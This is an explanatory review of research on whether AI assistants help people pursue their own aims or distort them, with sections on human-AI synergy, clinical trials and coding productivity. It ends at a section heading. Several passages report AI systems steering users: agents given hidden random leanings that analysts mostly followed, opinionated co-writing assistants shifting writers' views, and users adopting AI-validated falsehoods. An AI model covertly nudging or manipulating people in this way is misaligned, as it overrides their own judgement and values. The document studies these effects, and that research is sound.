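# Does AI assistance help people reach their own goals or change them? Evidence from co-creation and decision-making research

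## What counts as helping with a person's goals, and what counts as distorting them?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, give advice and help people draft reports, design products, analyse data and plan their lives, all in ordinary language. Most are built on a large language model (LLM), which learns to write and converse from large amounts of text. Some also work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. Researchers in computing, psychology and economics have mostly measured whether assistants make work faster or better. Fewer have studied whether people end up with what they set out to get or with something the assistant steered them towards. Separating the two requires definitions, because good help also changes people's minds.

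*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study of conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, includes the case of a resident deciding what to say about a local project that would clear a forest. Suppose she wants the forest to stay and opens an assistant the evening before the public consultation closes.

Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant to write to her council objecting to a plan to clear forest. The assistant could speed up her work by putting the objections she types into the format the council wants. It could clarify her aim by asking whether she opposes all clearing or only the stretch along the stream, a question she had never asked herself. It could replace her aim if she requests "a comment on the forest plan", gets a courteous page that welcomes the investment and suggests some replanting, and sends it because it is late. Or it could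 shift her aim, so that after an hour of conversation about jobs and housing she thinks the economic case should win, and writes that.

All four comments might look equally polished to the council. If the assistant replaced her aim, the comment misreports what she wanted at dinner and still wants. If it shifted her aim, the comment accurately reports her view, but she did not hold that view at dinner. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes one way either can happen. People who wrote with an opinionated inline assistant moved from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's suggestions. A resident who starts by reading a draft asks herself whether it is good enough, which is easier than working out what she thinks.

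### Goals, means and stated intentions

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is whatever they do to get it. Keeping the forest is the resident's final goal, and the comment, its tone and its arguments are means. If the assistant swaps her paragraph on birdsong for one on flood risk, it has changed the means, and she would probably be pleased. The distinction is harder to draw when a means includes a concession. If she asks for something the planning committee will find reasonable, and the draft gives up half the forest to sound reasonable, the change of tactics has also sacrificed part of her goal.

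A person's stated intentions are a poor guide to their goals because the instructions they type are a hurried summary of what they want. An assistant can follow those instructions exactly and still miss the person's aim, and it can sometimes serve that aim by questioning them. Help must therefore be judged against the aim the person would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view.

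Goal distortion is a change, caused by the assistant, in what a person pursues, says or chooses that the person would not endorse if they understood how it arose. This includes both replacing a person's aim and shifting it. The definition is hard to apply because a reader cannot tell from the finished comment what caused the change or whether the person would endorse it.

In this literature, "distortion" can also mean a change in how readers perceive writers and their views, as in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). A planning officer could misjudge how strongly the resident feels even though the resident's position has not changed.

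### Ownership, reliance and autonomy

Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text, idea or goal is one's own. Reliance is using an assistant's output as a basis for what one says or does. It can be slight or total. Sharma and colleagues grade dependence on AI from using it as one tool among many to being unable to function without it. Reliance becomes overreliance when someone accepts output that is wrong or that they had good reason to reject. Autonomy means acting from desires and values that are really one's own, and the main difficulty is determining which ones are.

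A person can have autonomy without a sense of ownership. A politician who delivers a speechwriter's text may feel little ownership of the sentences and still be fully autonomous, because she chose the position and checked the words. The reverse also happens. *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, describes an Anthropic trial that secretly gave each analyst's agent a randomly chosen leaning. It reports that 52% of those who answered the closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. That figure measures their sense of ownership and doesn't establish whose judgement it was.

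The best-known account of what makes a desire one's own comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, according to the passage quoted in Pomona College's course notes. A second-order desire is a desire about what to desire, and Frankfurt thought such desires were particularly characteristic of humans. He cared most about second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture handout gives his example of the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the desire to abstain to win. Addicts who take the drug anyway act on a desire they do not endorse. The resident who sends a bland draft because she is tired is a mild case of the same thing.

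Endorsement of this kind leads to a regress. If a second-order desire makes a first-order desire the person's own, something must also make the second-order desire theirs, and so on. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts the replies into structural ones (Frankfurt, Michael Bratman) and procedural ones (Gerald Dworkin, John Christman, Alfred Mele). Roughly, a structural account looks at how someone's attitudes fit together, and a procedural account looks at the process behind them. The regress matters in practice with AI, because an assistant that someone talks to every day for months could shape both what they want and their approval of wanting it. Their attitudes would then fit together very well, so a structural account might miss the assistant's influence.

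Quante (2012) explains in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy* that Christman's remedy was to ask how the person acquired the desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman set out in 1991. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not result from influences that inhibit self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

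The "would not have resisted" clause matters most here, since hardly anyone watches their opinions form while editing a draft. Philosophers still dispute whether a desire's origins matter. On a rival view, a desire becomes a person's own once they deliberately decide it is worth keeping, wherever it came from. On either view, researchers can use much the same test, telling people how the change came about and seeing whether they keep it.

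### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues wanted a definition they could apply to chat transcripts, so they limited it to one person in one situation. They consider people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are misaligned with their values. All three could happen in the forest case. The assistant might lead the resident to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but press her, without her realising, into the view that economic need should override environmental protection. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but, short of time, ask for a draft and submit a comment that misstates her position. An assistant that manoeuvres a supporter of the project into opposing it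 does the same kind of damage.

They use "values" as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz does, to mean guiding principles that hold across situations, as opposed to a preference that applies on one occasion. They also carefully explain what the concept excludes.

- Behaviour change is not enough, because changing behaviour is what most technology is for. What counts is the effect on how accurately people see things and how well their actions match their values.
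- Deference can be harmless. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes enter relationships in which they hand over authority. It disempowers only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or misaligned actions.
- Loss of skill can be harmless too. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses GPS has lost a skill and, on this account, no power.

A person can also be disempowered without losing a skill. The resident who sends a misleading comment has been disempowered even though she is still fully able to write an honest one tomorrow. Sharma and colleagues do count the loss of a skill as disempowerment when the skill is integral to perceiving accurately, sensing what one values or acting on it. Their definition leaves open the important question of whether drafting one's own argument is such a skill or is more like celestial navigation.

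Transcripts seldom show what a person's values are, so the study mostly rates the *potential* for disempowerment. It compares this to the position of a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Every consultation has that potential, but it does harm only if the doctor's actions depart from what the patient considers to be in their own interest. The study reports severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but it mostly did not observe whether those conversations led to harm.

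Goal distortion and situational disempowerment overlap but are not identical. A false belief that changes nothing the resident says or chooses is disempowering, but it doesn't distort a goal. Both ideas share a weakness because they depend on the assumption that people already have values to discover. Sharma and colleagues make this assumption when they describe values as something each person must discover for themselves.

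### The baseline problem

Decision research gives some reason to doubt that people's preferences are settled before they are asked about them. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments in which the way researchers asked a question changed which option people preferred. In one experiment, at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, players considered two bets. A safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. A long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when they named a minimum selling price for each, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had just chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

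Slovic argues that people give conflicting answers about the bets because they often have no stored ranking and build one as they answer. Economists tried to eliminate these reversals with better incentives and tighter controls, but mostly failed. Reversals also occur with environmental values. In a study by Irwin and colleagues that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of respondents reversed themselves in this way. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection that shares its title with Slovic's paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people constructing preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. An AI-written draft gives people many cues from which to construct a preference.

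This is the baseline problem. If the resident had no settled view when she opened the assistant, there is no earlier goal to compare with the one she finished with, so it is unclear what the assistant could have distorted. The problem applies to experts too. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian report on the Anthropic trial, relays the trial researchers' remark that experts often form their position while doing the analysis.

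Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Two teams also eliminated the reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has walked in that forest every week for thirty years probably does have a baseline.

Researchers can also measure preferences before the task starts. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues had 28 undergraduates rate job features, such as a cubicle or a long commute, before they saw any offers. The students then chose between two evenly balanced offers. When they rated the features again straight after choosing, their ratings had shifted to favour the job they picked. A week later, their desirability ratings were statistically indistinguishable from the starting ones. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift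 faded within 15 minutes.

The result is a little less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. The importance students assigned to the chosen job's weak points fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale of 0 to 8, and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. With 28 people, "no significant difference from baseline" is fairly weak evidence that ratings returned to baseline. Before the final ratings, the students also learned that both companies had moved away, so, unlike a resident whose name is on a public comment, they no longer had a choice to defend.

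Still, these students' preferences changed without an AI assistant, so a study that finds changes among AI users has to subtract the change that deciding causes by itself. And if asking about a preference helps to create it, a questionnaire before the task may create the baseline it is meant to record. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids much of this trouble because it does not require anyone to have had a prior view.

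### Teachers, co-authors and four tests

An obvious objection is that people change each other's aims constantly and are often grateful for it. A biology teacher might turn the resident from indifferent to fierce about the forest. A co-author might persuade a colleague to write a better book than the one she planned. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article about the Anthropic trial, makes a similar point that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument is not in itself a surrender of intellectual autonomy. If the argument is good, it is hard to see why it should matter that it came from software.

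Influence alone shouldn't count as distortion. A useful definition must allow that some of an assistant's influence is not distortion, and that teachers can sometimes distort. Slovic's review offers a starting point. It cites a proposal that people who elicit public values should work as architects of a defensible view instead of archaeologists uncovering a buried one, and it calls for the process to be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. It also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who says that doctors help construct their patients' preferences whether they like it or not, and should do so consciously and without domination. Four tests build on these ideas, and they apply to teachers as much as to machines.

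One way to tell helping from distorting is to check whether the push was arbitrary, meaning it would have gone the other way if something irrelevant had been different, such as a coin toss or the brand of assistant. A teacher's push usually has a reason that bears on the subject, but an assistant's may not. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes, in Russian, a warning from the Anthropic trial that AI preferences may be arbitrary and that nobody chose them. An arbitrary push doesn't necessarily lead to a bad answer. When every option is defensible, it leads to a defensible one, but the person should have chosen among them by their own values.

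Whether an influence distorts a person's goals depends partly on whether the person notices it. Students know they have a teacher and can allow for the teacher's influence, and a co-author's edits show up as tracked changes. People can't resist an influence they haven't noticed, which is why Christman's conditions refer to attention.

One test is whether the person would endorse the change after learning how it arose. Contentment is too weak a test, because people who have taken on a new view tend to be content with it. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who came to believe AI-validated falsehoods kept believing them and expressed no regret.

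Whether a change lasts is the hardest test to interpret. Learning lasts, and a preference that disappears within days was probably a response to momentary cues. But distortion can also last, and a brief shift still has an effect if the person submits a comment before it fades. Duration is better evidence of how serious a change is than of whether it was help.

Suppose the assistant tells the resident that the site is home to a protected newt and links to the survey, and her view becomes firmer. This counts as help even though her goal changed, because a fact changed it, she knew what had influenced her, she would be glad of it on reflection, and she will probably still care next month. If some quirk of training instead makes the assistant open with the jobs figures, and she doesn't notice the framing and would be annoyed to find out, that is distortion, even if her comment is well written.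 Many real cases will be less clear, such as when an arbitrary nudge influences someone who later decides they are happy with it. Informed endorsement should count most in those cases, because the definition of goal distortion depends on it.

### What each kind of study can show

The most common experiment randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. In an Anthropic experiment summarised in University of Texas at Austin's *AI & Our Work*, 52 junior software engineers learned a new programming library, some with an assistant and some without. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the tool. This method works well for measuring speed, quality and learning, but less well for goals. If residents with an assistant write comments that are kinder to the developer, the cause could be better information, less effort or the assistant's own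 leaning, and the comparison doesn't show which. If the assistant pushes some residents one way and some the other, the average may not change.

A sharper design varies which side the AI favours. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, and set the assistant to argue one side or the other. They measured both the opinions in the text and the writers' attitudes afterwards, which helps to distinguish a replaced aim from a shifted one. In the Anthropic trial, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options each agent would favour. This makes the direction arbitrary and avoids the baseline problem, because without any influence people should choose the agent's option about half the time.

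The raw match rate overstates the agent's influence. Let *f* be the share of choices that match the agent's leaning. Some choices would have been the same whichever way the coin fell, and half of those match by luck. If nobody deliberately goes against the agent, the share of choices that depended on the coin is 2*f* − 1, so a match rate of 75% means that half the choices depended on it. The design's weakness is realism. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered a single task and that the researchers had deliberately given the assistants a position to support. An experiment like this shows how far people can be moved, which may be much further than an ordinary assistant moves them.

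Usage logs show how people use AI when they aren't performing for an experimenter. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations, and Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, to study how people direct it. But logs have no comparison group, and they end when the chat does. If the resident regrets her comment a week later and never tells the assistant, she still looks satisfied in the log. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their count of actual harm as a likely lower bound, and they call for interviews, randomised trials and analysis that follows people across several sessions.

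Surveys can measure things that logs miss, including whether a text feels like the person's own and whether they stand by it. They are weakest at testing whether people noticed an influence, because respondents cannot report what they did not notice. Surveys work better as part of a larger design. For example, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 as the first wave of a study that includes randomly giving researchers access to Claude Code, so the experiment's results can be compared with earlier answers.

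## Do people working with AI do better than people or AI alone?

Most experiments on people and AI set a task with an answer key or a marking scheme, such as spotting fake reviews or diagnosing a patient, and compare scores. Augmentation means a person scores higher with AI than alone. Synergy means the person with AI also scores higher than the AI alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve. For example, someone who is bad at arithmetic does better with a calculator, but wouldn't be expected to do better than the calculator alone.

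### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI gets 80 right, the person gets 70 right, and both are right on 60. That leaves 20 cases where only the AI is right, 10 where only the person is right, and 10 where both are wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, because there are only two options. So they disagree on 30 cases, and the person's final score depends on whose answer they choose in those cases.

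Someone who always picked the right side would score 60 + 20 + 10 = 90. If the person instead sides with the AI in 75% of disagreements but can't tell good advice from bad, they would get 15 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right and 2.5 of the 10 where only they were right, for a total of 77.5. This is augmentation without synergy, because the person beats their own score of 70 but not the AI's 80.

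Let *a* be the share of correct AI advice the person follows when they disagree, and *b* the share of wrong advice they follow. Their score is 60 + 20*a* + 10(1 − *b*), or 70 + 20*a* − 10*b*. It passes the AI's 80 only if 20*a* − 10*b* is more than 10, which simplifies to

2*a* − *b* > 1.

A person who follows 90% of the AI's good advice has to reject more than 20% of its bad advice to do better than the AI alone. A person who follows 70% of the good advice has to reject more than 60% of the bad. Anyone who follows half the good advice or less can't do better than the AI, even if they reject all the bad advice.

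Trust alone can't raise the score above 80. If *a* and *b* are equal, the score is 70 + 10*a*, which reaches 80 only when trust is total. A higher score requires a gap between *a* and *b*, so the person must know something about when the AI is wrong. With other numbers too, a person beats a stronger AI only if the AI errors they catch outnumber the correct AI answers they reject.

### What 106 experiments found

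*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the experiments mostly tested people working with image classifiers and prediction models, before chat assistants became common.

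They used Hedges' *g* to pool results from such different tasks. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, with a small correction because small samples exaggerate the result. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is a fairly large gain. They did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The typical result therefore resembled that of the person who scored 77.5. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, since tests found signs of possible publication bias in that comparison, though not in the comparison with the better of the two.

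The results behind the average also varied, and almost none of the variation was due to chance. Some of it followed the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, combining them with AI led to losses (*g* = −0.27). For open-ended creation, such as writing a text or making an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so these tasks did not clearly show synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues did establish that the combination worked better for creation tasks than for decision tasks. However, only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation, and scores for individual pieces of creative work don't measure how varied people's work is.

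The bigger divide was between experiments in which the AI was better alone and experiments in which the person was. Where the AI was better, the combination lost to it (*g* = −0.54). Where the person was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). One set of experiments shows the contrast neatly, because the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the task changed. The AI was right 73% of the time in each of these two tasks:

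| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, and the bird result is hard to get without some such skill. But part of the reversal could come from arithmetic alone, because the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. In the 100-case example, a cautious person who follows 30% of the AI's good advice and 10% of its bad advice scores 75, below the AI's 80. If the abilities are swapped, so that the person scores 80 alone and the AI scores 70, the same habits give a score of 81, which beats both. The person is no better at telling good advice from bad, but now starts from the higher score, so even a small improvement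 counts as synergy.

### Does the pattern hold for newer AI?

Some evidence suggested the losses might fade. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes in a review of this literature that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The losses did not shrink in the team's follow-up, a meta-analysis limited to generative AI that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and has almost no overlap with the earlier studies. People with AI did better than people alone by a *g* of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

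The second figure rests on much less data. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI working alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the research team itself checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. That is good evidence that the numbers are accurate, but weaker evidence that the pipeline picked the right studies.

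The 2024 finding of synergy when the person was stronger than the AI (an effect of 0.46) now looks less certain. In the new experiments, people with AI clearly outperformed people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, synergy means outperforming the person alone, so the new experiments do not clearly reproduce the 2024 result.

Splitting the work looks more promising, since both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That fits the 100-case example, in which nearly all the trouble arises because both parties answer the same question in full and one of them has to choose between the answers. The evidence is only suggestive, because the team tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may differ in other ways. The 2024 meta-analysis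 found just three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to settle the question.

### Doctors and tutors

Several trials have tested doctors, and in most of them the AI alone had the highest score. These trials address the fair objection that much of this research pools professionals with students and online crowdworkers, even though professionals might know better when to overrule a machine.

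*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), prompted many of the other trials. They gave 50 physicians written cases and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, alongside their usual resources. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians using conventional resources, though *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that this comparison was exploratory. The same review describes a later trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without and took about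 two minutes longer per case.

The doctors in the first trial may not have known how to use a chatbot. To address that possibility, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 to work as a colleague. It was designed to form its own view of the case, compare it with the doctor's, and set out where they agreed and disagreed. Among the 70 clinicians who took part, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answers first and then revised them scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw any AI output.

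This is solid augmentation but not synergy, and it suggests that how people work with a model matters. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's main results, but 90% according to its abstract. Neither workflow scored significantly lower than the AI alone, but the AI's score rests on only 30 responses, too few to show that they performed equally well. The transcripts also suggest that the AI's "independent" analysis was influenced by the answers doctors had pasted in. If the AI repeats a doctor's mistakes, there are fewer disagreements for either to learn from.

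*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what goes wrong. Ninety-seven clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, worked on difficult cases and could list up to three diagnoses for each. Clinicians working without AI listed the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

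The clinicians in the AI group answered before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestion, so the trial shows how they used it. In 178 responses, their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of those and left 93 wrong, so *a* was about 0.48. By the formula above, that would rule out synergy, though the formula assumes two-option cases and these were open-ended. The raw counts also point against synergy. Only 69 first answers were right, and the clinicians abandoned just one of them for a wrong suggestion. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong on all 68 they kept, they would have gained fewer correct answers over GPT-5 than the 93 they lost by rejecting its correct suggestions. They did worse than GPT-5 because they rejected too many of those suggestions.

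The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, well below the 37.2% for the group that worked without AI. Maybe people try less hard when they expect a second opinion, or maybe the groups differed by chance. Either way, the before-and-after gain of 32 points overstates the AI's effect, and the 20-point gap between the randomly assigned groups is a better estimate. That gap was probably larger because the group without AI had no other reference sources, unlike the comparison group in Goh and colleagues' trial.

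Expertise can make people less likely to benefit from AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students well, with GPT-4 advising them. They did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Non-tutors tended to follow the advice and gained from it, while experienced tutors often overrode it when it was correct. Medical research shows a similar but less consistent pattern. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a forum post of a research abstract covering 52 clinical studies, reports that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones and that teams rarely got the full benefit of combining their strengths. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, but their trial was too small to rule one out.

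Researchers cannot yet estimate precisely how much AI helps doctors. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Scores for diagnosis and management rose by 4.88 points on average with AI, but the expected range for a new study's result ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41.

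### Can people learn when to trust it?

The experiments described so far may have made it unfairly hard for people to reject bad advice and keep good advice. People need some way to learn which is which, and most researchers never told participants whether they had been right.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 questions. In ten of the 74 studies, participants received outcome feedback, which told them the correct answer as they went along, usually after every question.

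Estimated synergy was higher in studies with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than in those without (*g* = −0.17). Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and the estimated difference between them was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Berger and colleagues call this finding tentative, which seems right.

Many AI systems explain their advice by giving reasons or highlighting the words or parts of an image that led to it. The 2024 meta-analysis found that these explanations made no significant difference to synergy. Berger and colleagues split the studies with explanations by whether they also gave feedback. Explanations without feedback were associated with clear losses (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Explanations with feedback were associated with an estimated gain of 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the group included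 only 24 comparisons. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

A likely reason is that an explanation can make advice more convincing whether or not it is correct, which raises both *a* and *b*. Suppose an AI flags a hotel review as fake and highlights the phrase "my husband and I". A participant who never sees the correct answers can only judge whether that sounds plausible. One who sees them might notice after twenty reviews that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights phrases about family and usually right when it highlights vague praise. The participant can then use the highlighting to judge when the AI is likely to be wrong, which can widen the gap between *a* and *b*. With feedback but no explanation, the participant can learn how often the AI is right, but has less information for deciding which cases to doubt.

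Not every explanation helps in this way. In *AI Knows Best?*, neither style of explanation significantly improved performance, and both slowed people down. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, the format of the AI's advice made a large difference. Neither physicians who got the model's standard output nor those who got a list of possible diagnoses did clearly better than physicians without AI.

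None of the ten feedback studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or go without it, so the comparison is between studies that also differ in many other ways. A team that shows people the answers may also choose tasks people can learn, pay them for accuracy, or use an AI whose mistakes are easier to recognise. Any of these could raise synergy by itself. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 2024 meta-analysis's other study features added alongside feedback, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 models. That helps, but it can't account for differences that nobody recorded. They describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary the chance to learn.

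Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, have since run an experiment that does vary feedback, though it measures reliance rather than synergy. In one part, students discussed four reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was either always right or always wrong. Half of the students, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each question. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence.

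With feedback, 67% of students gave in to the assistant that had been right before, compared with 21% for the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. So feedback causes people to adjust their trust, but a few rounds of conversation without it did not teach students which assistant to believe. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar result in a simpler setting, where people who received AI recommendations without explicit feedback showed no learning overall.

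But the last question gives reason to doubt that feedback will produce synergy. The assistant's advice was wrong, and 67% of the students who had watched it succeed four times dropped a correct answer to follow it. They had learned that the assistant was good, but they couldn't learn when it was bad because they hadn't seen it make a mistake. In the formula, a good track record raises both *a* and *b*, which can bring a person level with a better AI but never past it. Feedback probably helps most when people see enough of the AI's failures to find a pattern in them.

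### What the scores leave out

Every error counts equally in an average accuracy score. Vaccaro and colleagues give the examples of reading medical scans and deciding on bail, where a rare mistake can be terrible. A hospital might sensibly keep a radiologist who lowers the average a little but catches the one error in a thousand that would kill someone, so synergy is the wrong test in that case.

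High scores on written cases may also be a poor guide to what happens to patients. In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers in Kenya treated 9,691 patients in 2025, some with help from an LLM and some without. The trial measured whether treatment failed within 14 days, which is much closer to what patients care about than a score on a written case. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The AI seemed safe, and any benefit was probably modest.

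Even so, the researchers chose the goal. That is reasonable for an infection, which doctor, patient and researcher all want gone, but it works less well for the resident writing to her council about the forest. There is no correct answer to how much forest she should be willing to give up, so there is no "AI alone" score to compare with hers, and neither *a* nor *b* means anything until someone decides which advice was correct.

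Scores can't detect goal distortion when more than one answer is defensible. In the earlier example of 100 cases, if both answers were defensible in all 30 disagreements, a fair marker would accept either. Someone who sided with the AI in 75% of those disagreements would give up their own choice in 22 or 23 cases without losing any points.

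## Does faster work bring people closer to what they wanted?

Many people use an assistant to save time or get more done, but getting through more work doesn't always bring them closer to what they wanted. If an assistant drafts the resident's comment in two minutes instead of an evening, the forest is no safer unless the council reads the comment and changes its mind.

Software is a good place to study this gap because programmers leave dated records of most steps between writing code and someone using it. A programmer saves a set of related changes as a commit. When the work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the main version. Each project keeps its code in a repository, and its owners occasionally publish a numbered version, called a release, for people to use.

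### From code to users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting software. They measured how each developer's activity changed after adopting an AI tool, then subtracted the change seen in a similarly active developer one year earlier. Using the earlier year helps exclude people whose AI use went undetected from the comparison group. They studied three types of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that edit code alongside a developer; and agents that complete an assigned task alone. The combined effect of adopting all three shrinks at each step towards a finished product.

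| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. AI tends to write wordy code, which may inflate the figure in the first row, but that can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. The releases figure is the least reliable because it covers only developers who were already publishing releases before they adopted the tool, and most were not. Among users of agents that work alongside the developer, those using Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimated increases for users of GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

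Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort. Suppose AI multiplies what arrives at a stage by *A*, and people put in the same effort there as before. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the model multiplies that stage's output by

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 43%, and at the stage after that by 25%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, because someone still has to decide what the code is for, check it and fit it together. The paper describes the model as highly stylised, and agents that work alongside developers produced larger gains in the middle stages than it predicts, probably because they also do some of the later work, such as opening pull requests. Less of the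 gain may therefore be lost between stages as AI takes on more of the later work.

Releasing software doesn't guarantee that anyone will want it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions also rose sharply. But each month's new apps got no more ratings or downloads in total in their first three months than earlier months' apps had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

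The extra apps may be poor, or they may be decent apps competing for the same limited attention. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and new apps may also need more time to attract users. Downloads are the wrong measure for some developers. Someone who builds an app to track her mother's medicines needs only one user. But most people who publish in an app store presumably want an audience, and this evidence suggests that more of them are failing to find one.

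### A company that set out to double its output

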